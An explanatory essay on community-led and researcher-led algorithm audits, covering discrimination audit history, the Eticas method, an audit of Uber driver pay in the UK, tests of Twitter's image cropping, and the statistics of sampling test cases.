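# Community-led and researcher-led algorithm audits: sampling, data quality and public accountability

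## What community-led and researcher-led audits are

An algorithm audit systematically tests an algorithmic system through its inputs and outputs to find out how it behaves and whom it harms. Auditors usually cannot read the system's code. They give the system test cases (search queries, photographs, job applications, whole user accounts), record the outputs, and look for patterns such as worse results for one group of people than another.

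Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) observe in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that almost any empirical study of an algorithm is now called an audit, including simple accuracy checks and direct inspection of code. The term comes from the social sciences, where it has a much narrower meaning. An audit study there is a field experiment that measures discrimination by real decision makers.

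The two main kinds of algorithm audit differ in who runs them. In a community-led audit, people who use the system or live with its decisions choose most of the questions and test cases. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how small business owners on the review site Yelp worked together to investigate whether its review filter was biased against businesses that did not advertise there. In a researcher-led audit, a central team of researchers, journalists or officials controls the questions, the test cases and the data collection. One of the paper's examples is a study of partisan bias in Google search, in which researchers used a survey and a browser extension to collect people's search results.

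Some community-led audits, called organic audits, have no organiser. They start when a complaint spreads on social media, as when Twitter users began testing whether the site's image cropping favoured white faces.

### A range of control

Many audits fall between community-led and researcher-led, and the number of people taking part is a poor guide to where. One team hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to test shopping sites for price discrimination. The researchers keep all the control in audits like this, even though many people take part. Shen and colleagues point out that the workers carry out subtasks someone else has designed, often without knowing the audit's overall direction.

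For ImageNet Roulette, Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen built a web tool that let anyone try out a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The public chose which pictures to put in and argued about the results among themselves. In The Markup's Citizen Browser, which Vecchione and colleagues cite, the newsroom did the investigating instead, using data from volunteers who installed a custom browser that recorded data from their own Facebook and YouTube accounts.

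It helps to ask who picks the question, who picks the test cases, who collects the data, who interprets it, and who decides what to do with the result. An audit that divides these decisions between a community and researchers is a hybrid audit, a form much older than algorithms.

### Self-surveys

Both kinds of audit grew out of work on racial discrimination in the United States, where control shifted from communities towards researchers over some sixty years. The psychologist Frances Cherry and the economist Marc Bendick tell much of this history in a chapter of *Audit Studies* (2018), edited by S. Michael Gaddis. After the Second World War, hundreds of civic and religious groups wanted to improve race relations. Most had no legal powers, and in many places no law forbade discrimination, so they needed facts to persuade people. One way to gather them was the community self-survey, in which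 residents collected data about their own town with advice from researchers.

Trenton, New Jersey, held a human relations self-survey in the early 1950s. *Findings of the Trenton, New Jersey Human Relations Self-Survey*, by the newspaper reporter William Dwyer, describes about 250 volunteers who worked on it in their spare time for a year and some forty local organisations that sponsored it, from the Chamber of Commerce to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. Volunteers telephoned 105 restaurants, taverns and hotels and asked whether they accepted Black patrons. Of the 93 that gave a usable answer, 46 said yes, 18 said no and 29 were evasive.

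This was a rough measurement. Dwyer mentions no matching calls on behalf of white customers, and an establishment that agreed by telephone to serve Black customers might not have served them well in person. The volunteers nonetheless concluded that a Black resident could realistically expect equal treatment in only one establishment in four, but Dwyer does not link this figure to any count. The residents had help from staff of the Race Relations Department at Fisk University, a historically Black university in Nashville, who gave technical direction and prepared the findings.

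In 1951 the researcher Claire Selltiz and the housing activist Margot Haas Wormser published a manual for self-surveys that included the paired test, in which two people alike in everything except the trait under study approach the same business and the auditor compares how it treats them. Selltiz and Wormser wanted residents to be responsible for every phase of the work. When they advised a segregated New Jersey town they called "Northtown", the local committee accepted random sampling, parallel interviews with minority and other residents, and publication of the results, but refused the paired tests. Members could not agree on how far to embarrass local employers in public, and there were rumours that Communists were behind the study. The committee kept the rigorous sampling and gave up the most direct evidence, which is close to the opposite of what one would expect from a community-led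 audit.

Selltiz had more success in Manhattan, with a citizens' committee worried about the treatment of non-white diplomats at the new United Nations headquarters. She designed the study, trained the testers and analysed the data. In June 1950 they audited 62 restaurants. None refused to serve the testers of colour, but restaurants gave them worse tables and service. The committee then took over, meeting owners' associations and unions, asking for pledges of equal treatment and distributing 10,000 copies of a pamphlet. A second audit in 1952 found significantly less discrimination. New York State had just strengthened its enforcement, though, so Cherry and Bendick leave open how much the committee contributed.

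Partnerships of this kind faded in the late 1950s. Cold War suspicion made activism risky for academics, and prestige in their disciplines moved to laboratory experiments and mathematical models. A widely used methods textbook had a full chapter on community self-surveys in 1951, but the chapter was dropped from the 1959 edition.

### Housing audits

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 gave audits a new purpose, because evidence of discrimination could now win a lawsuit. In Milwaukee, the same people worked on both kinds of audit within about two years, and one of them, Fred Freiberg, gives an account in *Prove It!* (2019).

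Freiberg became an organiser for a neighbourhood group, the Sherman Park Community Association, in 1976. Its president had recently spoken to the city's estate agents about racial steering, the practice of showing Black and white buyers homes in different areas, and the audience had drowned him out with chants of "Prove it!" To gather proof, the association recruited volunteers, who were trained by Joseph Battle, a Black estate agent from Cleveland. Matched Black and white testers visited offices of four of Wisconsin's largest real estate companies over 14 months and found steering at all four. The association and 39 of its testers complained to the federal government and then sued. Two of the companies went out of business, a third gave up residential sales, and the fourth settled and paid damages. Freiberg credits the lawsuit with all four outcomes. The settlement did follow directly from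 the case, but he is a participant looking back four decades later, and firms also close for other reasons.

Around the same time, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development commissioned a national study. Wienk, Reid and colleagues (1979), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets*, report on 3,264 paired tests carried out in 40 metropolitan areas in 1977 by about 300 Black and 300 white testers. Local groups sponsored the work in each area, but the organisers set the protocol centrally. Testers studied a 37-page manual, received six hours of training and made practice visits. They filled in standard forms out of sight of the agent and could not compare notes with their partners until testing in their area was over. The organisers drew the agencies at random from newspaper advertisements. They designed the procedure mainly for evaluation and secondarily for bringing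 cases against particular landlords.

Wienk and colleagues' main measure was the share of pairs in which the white tester did better minus the share in which the Black tester did better. The subtraction cancels out differences unrelated to race, as long as those fall equally on both sides. On whether housing was available at all, the result was 27% for rentals and 15% for sales. They also calculated that if 27% of rental agents discriminate, a Black renter who visits four of them has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.73⁴) of meeting discrimination at least once.

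These estimates were solid for the country as a whole but weak for any one city, because most cities had only 30 to 50 tests of each type. A local group that lent its people to the study therefore learned rather little about its own city. In one area with an estimate of 30%, the true level could have been anywhere from 3% to 57%.

The Milwaukee coordinators, including Freiberg, were not content with that. Against instructions, they analysed the city's tests themselves and found some kind of race-based difference in about 45% of rental tests and 63% of sales tests. The published federal index for Milwaukee is 14% for rentals and 33% for sales. Freiberg does not explain how the coordinators scored a test, but much of the gap probably arises because the federal index covers only housing availability and subtracts the pairs in which the Black tester was treated better. Both counts may be correct,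 since the coordinators' count is suited to finding cases to bring and the federal index to estimating the net disadvantage across a market.

### Résumés in place of people

Live testers are expensive, so from the start some researchers used written applications instead. In these correspondence studies, researchers invent applicants, send out applications that differ in a chosen trait, and count the replies. Gaddis traces the first one to Britain in 1969, with 256 applications for 128 jobs. The method became dominant after 2004, when *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, showed how much a small academic team could do with it.

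Researchers answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers, usually with four résumés each, and assigned the names at random. They gave 2,435 résumés names common among white Americans and 2,435 names common among Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Résumés with white names therefore got about 50% more callbacks.

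That last figure means Black applicants were about 33% less likely to get a callback, since 6.45 is two thirds of 9.65. People often get this wrong, including Vecchione and colleagues, who write that Black applicants were about 50% less likely. That would have meant a callback rate of about 4.8%.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used résumés instead of human testers for three reasons. Even carefully matched testers may differ in ways that an employer notices but that have nothing to do with race. Testers also know what the study is about, and those who expect discrimination may unintentionally behave differently in the interview. And because each pair is expensive to train and send out, a study has few pairs, so one badly matched pair can strongly affect the result. Randomly assigning names to résumés removes the first two problems, and résumés are cheap enough to send in large numbers, which addresses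 the third.

The researchers also acknowledged the study's limits. A callback is not a job, names are an imperfect signal of race, and newspaper advertisements are only one route to work. In their breakdown by advertisement, nobody got a callback for 83% of the advertisements, while employers favoured white names in 8.4% of cases and Black names in 3.5%. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the study is strong evidence about the labour market. But it is very weak evidence about any particular employer, because a reply to one résumé out of four proves almost nothing about the firm that sent it.

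### What Cherry and Bendick think was lost

Cherry and Bendick do not dispute that the newer studies are more rigorous. But they argue that researchers gained this rigour by cutting their ties with the communities that had the problem, and lost more by doing so than they noticed.

Part of the loss is scientific, because a résumé reaches only the first stage of hiring. An employer who feels obliged to interview a mixed group of candidates and then hires only the white ones will look fair in a correspondence study, but live testers who continue to the job offer can detect the discrimination. The findings can also be harder to act on. In many modern designs, each employer or lender receives just one application, and the researchers compare the two groups statistically. This is efficient, but it cannot show that any particular employer or lender treated two people differently. Cherry and Bendick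 call the result "a villainy without villains". A community group usually wants to name the employer or lender responsible, and often would not support a study that could not identify one.

Testers also come back with stories that move judges and legislators in a way callback rates do not. In the older projects, working together on the audit was itself an aim, because it strengthened the groups that would later have to press for change. Academic careers offer very little reward for gathering these stories or strengthening these groups.

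Cherry and Bendick also claim that the sacrifice is often unnecessary, but the evidence for this is thinner. One of their examples is an audit of expensive Manhattan restaurants that Bendick ran with a restaurant workers' organisation in 2006 and 2007. The 37 volunteer testers, mostly members of the organisation, applied in matched pairs for jobs as servers at restaurants that had advertised or that the team picked at random from published lists. Testers of colour were only 55% as likely as their white partners to get a job offer, and 31% of the restaurants treated them substantially worse. The community used the results in its campaigns. Because most of the testers came from an organisation campaigning on the issue under test, Bertrand and Mullainathan's worry about testers' expectations applies most strongly here. The example shows that one project can combine community involvement with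 a good deal of rigour, but not that it can do so without any sacrifice.

### The trade-off as stated in 2021

Vecchione and colleagues applied this argument to algorithms. The tension between control and community remains, but they note that one of the old objections is weaker here. An algorithm audit usually examines a single identifiable system, so the party at fault, if there is one, can be named.

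Vecchione and colleagues argue that community-led audits can surface biases and test cases that others overlook. They also argue that these audits raise awareness and mobilise people far more than a researcher-led audit is likely to. This increases public accountability, meaning that someone with power over the system has to answer for the finding and faces consequences if the answer is inadequate. But they expect community-led audits to have weaker experimental control, less systematic sampling, and poorer data from volunteers with less training. Returning control to researchers, for instance by having them recruit a representative panel, can fix the choice of test cases, but they think this is less likely to engage a community or build its skills. They suggest combining the two approaches, with researchers using community results to decide where to probe.

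This is a plausible reading of the history, and it has shaped how people talk about the choice. But Vecchione and colleagues based it on that history and a few recent episodes, such as the Twitter cropping tests and a viral complaint about Apple Card credit limits, not on measurements. They did not compare a set of community-led audits with a set of researcher-led ones on accuracy or consequences, and their wording ("can", "may", "likely") is suitably careful.

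The paper also compares communities with two different groups. It credits them with finding cases that a company's internal auditors overlook, but faults them on control and sampling relative to a centralised team of researchers. An outside research team might well find the cases that a company's own staff had missed, and the paper leaves open whether a community would still find more.

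## Deciding what the audit must show and who sets its questions

Whether a community or a research team should run an audit depends largely on what the audit has to show. An auditor may want to claim that a system sometimes behaves harmfully, that it does so at a certain rate, that a trait such as race causes the behaviour, or that a named organisation is responsible for it. These claims need different evidence, and an auditor can easily gather evidence for one and then announce another.

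### Four kinds of claim

One well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour occurs, as long as other people can check it. Communities find such cases easily because they encounter them in daily life. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they had access to the same assets, and many other people reported similar gaps. Vecchione and colleagues note that the thread had no systematic sampling or experimental control. It was still reasonable evidence that such gaps existed, but not of how common they were or whether sex caused them. New York's financial regulator later investigated and cleared Apple of wrongdoing.

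Even a modest claim depends on the test conditions. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Amazon's face recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had not set the confidence threshold to 99%, the level Amazon recommended for public safety uses. The ACLU answered that it had used the default, 80%. An auditor who expects such an argument should record the settings and be able to show that real users choose them.

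*Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a project in which community members without auditing expertise used a structured list of harms and guided questions to identify concrete harms from their own experience. They considered hypothetical scenarios rather than particular systems in use, so their results are a useful guide to what an auditor should look for but do not yet establish that any deployed system causes those harms.

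To estimate how common a harm is, an auditor has to define all the relevant cases, draw a sample in which each has a known chance of selection, and count the harmful ones. Five hundred complaints on social media could come from a thousand users or from ten million, so the count alone doesn't show prevalence. Researchers who control the sampling can estimate it much more easily, as Wienk and colleagues did when they drew housing agencies at random from newspaper advertisements. But they can also make mistakes, and Vecchione and colleagues criticise an audit firm's report on HireVue's automated assessment of job applicants because the firm reported no bias without describing the data it had used. A rate measured in one population may not hold in another, so readers could not tell whom the result applied to.

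To show that a trait causes the behaviour, the auditor has to compare cases that differ in the trait and in nothing else that matters, either by matching them or by assigning the trait at random. This is again easier for researchers, because volunteers who submit their own cases differ from one another in many ways at once.

Many hiring algorithms do not take race or gender as an input, so they can disadvantage a group only through other variables. Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, for example, marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Most algorithm audits concerned with discrimination therefore leave the other differences between groups in place and measure whether the groups' outcomes, or the system's accuracy, differ too. That supports a claim that the system serves one group worse, but not that group membership is the reason. Vecchione and colleagues also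 report an objection to strict control from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who argue that race and gender are closely tied to much else in a person's life, so a test that holds everything else constant may leave out part of what it set out to measure.

Affected people usually know whose decision they are complaining about, which helps a community-led audit work out who is responsible. The auditor still has to show which organisation controlled the part that went wrong. With a CV-screening tool, that might be the firm that built the tool or the employer that chose its settings. Establishing this may require internal documents, which neither volunteers nor academics normally have.

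### Paired and unpaired designs

Experiments that test for cause use one of two designs, and the choice also affects whether the audit can name anyone. In a paired design, which the housing tests used, each decision maker receives both test cases. In an unpaired design, each receives only one, chosen at random.

Suppose an unpaired study found the callback rates that Bertrand and Mullainathan reported, 9.65% for white names and 6.45% for Black names. Of every 1,000 employers that received a Black name, about 936 would not call back. If the same employers had received a white name instead, about 904 would not have called back, so around 32 more would have. But the researchers saw how each employer treated only one kind of applicant, so they cannot tell those 32 apart from the rest of the 936, who would not have called back a white applicant either.

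Researchers often prefer unpaired designs anyway, because they are sometimes statistically more powerful and an employer that sees only one application is less likely to suspect a test. A single pair is not conclusive about an employer either, since its results can differ by luck, but repeated pairs give stronger evidence. If a firm has no preference, a pair in which only one applicant succeeds is equally likely to favour either applicant, so five such pairs would all go against the Black applicant only about 3% of the time (1/2⁵).

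An audit of a single algorithm avoids the problem even when the test cases are unpaired, because they all go to the same system and any difference in the averages comes from that system.

### The Eticas method

An organiser who knows which claim the audit must support still has to settle who chooses the question. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, in *Community-led AI Audits*, set out a nine-step method from the Eticas Foundation, an organisation that audits algorithms from the outside together with civil society groups. They seldom assign a decision to one side outright, but their description implies roughly this balance:

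| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing a system | Auditors listen to communities and check for a way to access the system | Either side may propose; both agree |
| 2. Contextual analysis | Interviews, plus technical and policy research | The community describes the harms; auditors suggest hypotheses and check them with the community |
| 3. Stakeholder mapping | Listing developers, users and affected groups | Both, with the auditor as facilitator |
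| 4. Feasibility assessment | Finding out what data the auditor can legally obtain | Auditors |
| 5. Alliance building | Planning the research with community and civil society groups | Both; the community controls access to its own networks |
| 6. Methodology design | Setting the scope, questions, methods and timetable | Both in principle, with auditors consulting the community |
| 7. Data collection | Gathering inputs, outputs and experiences | Depends on the method: the community may lead or only observe |
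| 8. Data analysis | Statistical and qualitative analysis | Auditors on the system, the community on its own experience |
| 9. Recommendations | Writing reports and proposing remedies | Both |

The Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* of 2023 lists the same nine steps for auditors in general, but the later version gives communities more control over some of them. In the guide, auditors begin by selecting a system, whereas in the later version they begin by listening to communities. Alliance building changes from establishing relationships with communities to designing the research with them. The recommendations, originally meant for developers and regulators, should now serve the community's own campaign. The summaries of the most technical steps, the feasibility assessment and the data analysis, are word for word the same in both versions.

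How much a community can do also depends on the method. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues rank seven methods by how directly the community takes part. The highest-ranked is an experiment in which members help design the tests and carry them out as real users. The lowest-ranked are scraping, which means sending a platform repeated queries and collecting the results, and reading source code. In both, the community is only "an advisor and an observer". The experiment with real users offers a good deal of both participation and ability to isolate causes, so the two do not always conflict. They warn, however, that such experiments are hard to run on a large scale, and that crowdsourcing, in which users hand over records of their ordinary use, cannot by itself determine where a bias comes from.

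In the three case studies that Galdon-Clavell and colleagues describe, community organisations mainly supplied knowledge and access. For an audit of RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, the rights group Iridia helped find interviewees, win their trust and interview them. Cedown Jerez, which supports people with Down syndrome, recruited volunteers to test an insurer's face analysis system. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which works with Roma communities, shared its data on where Roma settlements are for an audit of ride-hailing platforms. Eticas could hardly have replaced this help. But Galdon-Clavell and colleagues do not say that the community chose the question in any of the three cases. In the insurance audit, the question seems to have come from Eticas. According to its guide, Eticas noticed that earlier research had found face recognition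 biased against women and people of colour but had not tested it on disabled people.

Galdon-Clavell and colleagues keep auditors so involved because, they argue, audits that leave the work to individual users burden people who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case. That is a fair point, but these three audits are better described as hybrid because auditors keep so much of the control.

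### The audit of Uber in the UK

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of how a community shaped an audit's questions. The Oxford researchers spent two years working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain and use data about their work. They analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024, using records obtained from Uber through subject access requests, which are legal demands for a person's own data.

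Uber used to calculate fares from distance and time and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the UK by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, and Uber stopped showing drivers what the passenger had paid.

Two of the researchers regularly worked in Worker Info Exchange's office and went to union meetings and protests. They drafted graphs of pay, waiting time and Uber's share. A few months after dynamic pricing arrived, one researcher and one organiser presented the graphs to 15 drivers, all members of Worker Info Exchange who wanted to learn from their own data.

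The drivers kept raising dynamic pricing, so the researchers built the audit around a comparison of the periods before and after its introduction. Some drivers suspected that Uber offered less work to people who turned jobs down, so the researchers checked whether acceptance rates were linked to hourly pay. Others complained of longer waits between jobs, or doubted that Uber still kept only 25% of the fare. One driver who earned £32 for a trip had asked the passenger and learned that the fare was £64. Drivers also complained that pay had become hard to predict, and the researchers built a set of statistical models in response. The researchers had already drafted several of the measures, including hourly pay and Uber's share, so the drivers mostly refined the list.

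They also cared about what counts as working time. An employment tribunal decided that Uber drivers are working whenever they have the app on, are in the area where they are licensed, and are ready and willing to accept trips. The UK Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021). Uber pays only for the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. Binns and colleagues divided the same payments by the hours under each definition. For 2020 to 2024, average pay was £29.46 an hour on Uber's definition and £15.98 on the tribunal's, before fuel, insurance and other costs. By these figures, drivers spent around 46% of their available time waiting.

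The choice of definition also changes how large the decline in pay looks. From the year before dynamic pricing to the year after, inflation-adjusted hourly pay fell 14% on the tribunal's definition, from £22.20 to £19.06, and 3% on Uber's, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the fall therefore came from longer waits, which Uber's definition leaves out.

Among 114 drivers with records covering both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. Binns and colleagues say this drop is larger than the one for all drivers, but that does not match the figures they print. Perhaps they adjusted only one of the two comparisons for inflation.

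### Uber's share and the question of cause

The result on Uber's share of fares is easy to misreport because the mean share stayed at 25%, as Uber had said, while the median rose from 25% to 29%. The two can differ because the share now varies so much between fares. If Uber keeps 30% of four fares and 5% of a fifth, the mean is 25% and the median is 30%. In the real data, Uber kept more than half of some fares, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

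Uber also tended to keep a larger share of the more expensive fares, which doesn't show up in an average that counts every trip equally. For example, if Uber keeps 30% of a £40 fare and 20% of a £10 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £14 of the £50, or 28%. This helps explain how the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver but before its other costs, could rise by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70, while its mean share stayed the same. Uber's records changed, so the researchers had no usable fares for the year immediately before dynamic pricing. Their earlier figure comes from January 2020 to February 2022.

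The University of Oxford (2025) announced that Uber's commission had risen from around 25% to 29%, without explaining that this was the median, and BBC News' *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* repeated the claim. Sharp's report for the Trades Union Congress, *The human price of dynamic pay*, gives the median correctly but omits the unchanged mean. Sharp also writes that dynamic pay "reduces pay", a stronger claim than the researchers make.

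Binns and colleagues attribute the new variation in Uber's share directly to dynamic pricing, but say their design cannot isolate its effect on pay, waiting times or predictability. Passenger demand, traffic, the number of drivers and drivers' own behaviour may all have changed at the same time. Some drivers at the session had blamed low pay on a recruitment drive that put too many cars on the road. The audit had no comparison group of drivers still on the old system, so it cannot separate the effect of recruitment from that of the new algorithm.

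The predictability result also applies only to the period around a change in Uber's pricing. Models trained on trips from 2022 could not predict pay in 2023, but models trained on 2023 trips explained about 89% of the variation in pay in 2024. Pay had not become random after the change, but what drivers had learned over the years stopped being useful for a while.

The audit is therefore strong evidence that Uber sometimes keeps more than half of a fare, and Uber is clearly responsible because it sets both the fare and the driver's pay. The rates are for 258 volunteers out of about 100,000 drivers. The audit does not prove that dynamic pricing lowered hourly pay.

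### Should a party to the dispute choose the measures?

Worker Info Exchange was not a neutral partner. Its director, James Farrar, was one of the two drivers named as claimants in the Supreme Court case, and TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reports that the organisation responded to the findings by calling for a ban on dynamic pay. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that Worker Info Exchange International has since sued Uber in Amsterdam. People with this much at stake may choose only the measures that make their opponent look bad, and an audit can then mislead even if all its numbers are correct. The main measures in the Uber audit all followed drivers' concerns. None covered, for example, whether passengers waited less for a car, which Uber might have wanted to count in its favour.

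BBC News says Worker Info Exchange commissioned the study. Binns and colleagues describe a partnership and credit the Oxford Martin School, part of the University of Oxford, with supporting the work. But they also say they wanted the audit to fit into "existing struggles for worker justice".

Uber's own measures are not neutral either. Its definition of working time, which the courts had already rejected, makes pay look almost twice as high. Uber told the BBC that its average weekly share had "remained stable for several years", which fits the mean but leaves out the spread. In TaxiPoint's report, Uber pointed to total driver earnings of over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up on the year before. Total earnings can rise because there are more drivers or trips, even while each driver earns less per hour.

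Letting outside experts choose would not remove the problem. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) points out that expert auditors use their discretion wherever a requirement is ambiguous, and that platforms have an incentive to choose auditors according to their benchmarks.

Any choice of measures will probably reflect somebody's interests, but that does not mean the drivers chose well. The pay figures are credible mainly because Binns and colleagues reported them under both definitions and published their code and data. They also reported that the mean share was unchanged, although this supported Uber. They handled Uber's weekly formula for its share less well. That formula subtracts passenger discounts and charges such as tolls. They rejected it partly on principle and partly because the records did not link these amounts to particular trips, so readers cannot compare the two versions.

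The timing also gave the audit some protection, because the 15 drivers met too soon after the change to have seen a full year of results. An organiser with a partisan partner could get the same protection deliberately by writing down the measures before anyone sees the data and including at least one that the company would have chosen.

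## Choosing the test cases

An auditor can choose test cases either to find a failure or to measure how common it is. An auditor looking for a failure should test the cases most likely to produce one. Choosing cases this way makes a measurement unreliable, because the share of failures then depends mostly on how the auditor picked the cases.

### The arithmetic of searching

If a harm affects a proportion p of all cases and an auditor tests n of them at random, the chance of finding the harm at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the harm affects 1 case in 2,000, the chance of finding it with 1,000 random tests is 1 − (1 − 1/2000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%, so even a careful audit of that size would probably miss it. The auditor would need about 6,000 tests to have a 95% chance of finding it.

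Suppose that the harm falls entirely on one group, which accounts for 1 case in 40, and that it affects 1 in 50 of the group's cases. The overall rate is still 1 in 2,000, since 1/40 × 1/50 = 1/2000. If members of the group run 100 tests on cases like their own, they find the harm with probability 1 − (1 − 1/50)¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A random sample of 1,000 cases is much less likely to find it, despite being ten times as large, because only about 25 of those cases would come from the group.

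Researchers could do just as well if they knew which group to test, but often they don't, and they may also fail to recognise the harm when they see it. If they notice only half of the harmful outputs, the 39% falls to 22%. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image captioning system. The team learned only after release that the system also labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

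If n randomly chosen tests reveal no harm, the auditor can still be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 tests, that limit is 3 in 1,000, six times the true rate in the example above. An honest auditor would report the limit rather than declare the system free of the harm.

### Why complaints cannot give a rate

Imagine that 10,000 people each upload a picture of a white face and a Black face to a perfectly fair cropping tool. Half of them see the tool crop out the Black face, and 10% of those people post the result. The other half see it crop out the white face, and 1% of them post. The public then sees 500 posts that suggest racial bias and 50 that don't, so 91% of the posts suggest bias even though the tool is fair.

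If the tool instead cropped out the Black face 60% of the time, 600 posts would show that result and 40 would show the opposite, so the share would be 94%. Nobody could use the difference between 91% and 94% to work out the true rate without knowing how often people post each kind of result. More posts would not help, because people would select them in the same way. Volunteers can avoid the problem only if they choose their cases before seeing any output and report every result, including the unremarkable ones.

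### Twitter's check before release

Several groups tested the system Twitter (now X) used to crop photo previews, which gives us a rare chance to compare ways of choosing cases. From 2018 until May 2021, the site cropped pictures with a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first. The model scored every point on a grid, and the software cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point. Even if two faces scored almost equally, the preview showed only the higher-scoring one, and the result was the same every time anyone uploaded that picture.

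Before release, Twitter's staff joined two faces into one image in random order and recorded which face scored higher. They did this 200 times for each of four pairings: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female. Twitter reported in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that its analyses had shown no racial or gender bias, and admitted that it should have published the method at the time.

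Two hundred trials are too few to detect a small bias. One side has to win about 57% of them for the result to be statistically significant. Twitter later found that white faces won 54% of the time against Black faces, and a check of this size would miss that preference about four times out of five. It had about a 60% chance of detecting the 58% preference for women that Twitter also found later. Twitter did not say which photographs it used in the first check, and the choice may also have affected the result.

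Shen and colleagues argue instead that the failure arose because people used the cropping tool in ways Twitter's team had not anticipated. But the team had already considered putting a white face and a Black face in one picture, as users did in their best-known tests. The layout of those pictures is a more plausible example of unanticipated use.

### The users' tests of September 2020

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, recount how users began testing Twitter's image previews. Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and the preview showed only Madland, even after he flipped the image. Other users then tried their own pictures. The most famous test put Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell in one very tall picture, with so much white space between them that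 the preview could show only one. It showed McConnell whether he was at the top or the bottom.

Users also varied the picture to find out why. Engadget's *Twitter has 'more analysis to do' after algorithm shows possible racial bias* reports that the engineer Tony Arcieri got Obama into the preview only by inverting the colours. Changing the order of the photos and names made no difference, but another user found that a higher-contrast smile did. NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020) reports Twitter's reply that its testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias, but that it had "more analysis to do".

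These tests showed that the preview left out Black faces in some pictures, and they suggested that contrast mattered. They could not show how often this happened. One user tried to measure that with 92 trials using the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) note in *Image Cropping on Twitter* that this test, which used a plain white background, favoured Black faces. With 92 trials, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a small preference in either direction could easily be chance.

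Some users also complained that the previews favoured men over women, and some reported crops that showed a woman's body but cut off her head.

### Twitter's statistical audit of 2021

Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested these claims with celebrity photographs from Wikidata, a public database. They sorted 2,788 photographs into four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For every two groups, they drew 10,000 random pairs of photographs, one from each group, placed them side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. By this measure, a fair system would choose each group half the time.

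Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports its main results as differences from an even 50% split. The algorithm favored white people over Black people in 54% of comparisons, a difference of 4 percentage points. The difference was 7 points among women and 2 among men.

The audit confirmed the users' claim about race, but the effect was small. When comparing a white man with a Black man, as in the two famous pictures, the algorithm picked the white man only 52% of the time. It picked women over men 58% of the time, the opposite of the gender bias users had reported.

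Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of 1 point, which covers only the random selection of pairs from this collection. They had only 213 photographs of white women and used them repeatedly. A different set of portraits could easily change the result by more than a point.

The researchers also ran the model on each photograph separately and compared the scores. The preference for women remained, but the preference for white women over Black women shrank, and the preference for white men over Black men reversed. The racial result therefore depended partly on what else was in the picture. They suggest that light skin stood out against the dark backgrounds common in the collection, though they call this speculative.

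To test the complaint about women's bodies, the researchers used 100 photographs of women and 100 of men. All the pictures were fairly tall and had more than one area that the model rated highly. In each set, the crop missed the head in at most 3 photographs, usually because the model had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. The researchers found no evidence that the model had learned to focus on women's bodies.

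### An outside audit built on users' pictures

In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane got a very different answer by starting from the pictures users had complained about, which were full-length photographs of women on red carpets in front of walls covered in logos. The team collected 336 more photographs of that kind, none of them from a complaint. Twitter's software cropped 138 of them (41%) to the woman's body. The rate ranged from 19% to 79% across albums.

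Both teams may be right, because they measured different kinds of photograph, and neither figure is the rate for Twitter as a whole. They also found much the same cause. The model gave high scores to lettering and logos, which can draw the crop away from the face. The problem had looked negligible in Twitter's general sample, but the users' examples led researchers to a kind of photograph in which it was common.

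Prabhu and colleagues also copied the Obama and McConnell layout, using faces from the Chicago Face Database and 500 random pairs for each pairing. The table compares the results. The overall figures in the right-hand column pool their counts across pairings.

| Who won the preview | Twitter's 2021 audit | Prabhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White person over Black person, overall | 54% | 70% |
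| White woman over Black woman | 57% | 82% |
| White man over Black man | 52% | 59% |
| White woman over Black man | 63.5% | 90% |
| Woman over man, overall | 58% | 66% |

The users' layout thus produced a much larger racial gap than Twitter's own, though the two audits also used different photographs. When the team ran the pictures through Apple's cropping tool, it selected the Black man over the white man in 363 of 500 cases, so the pictures did not produce the same result on every system.

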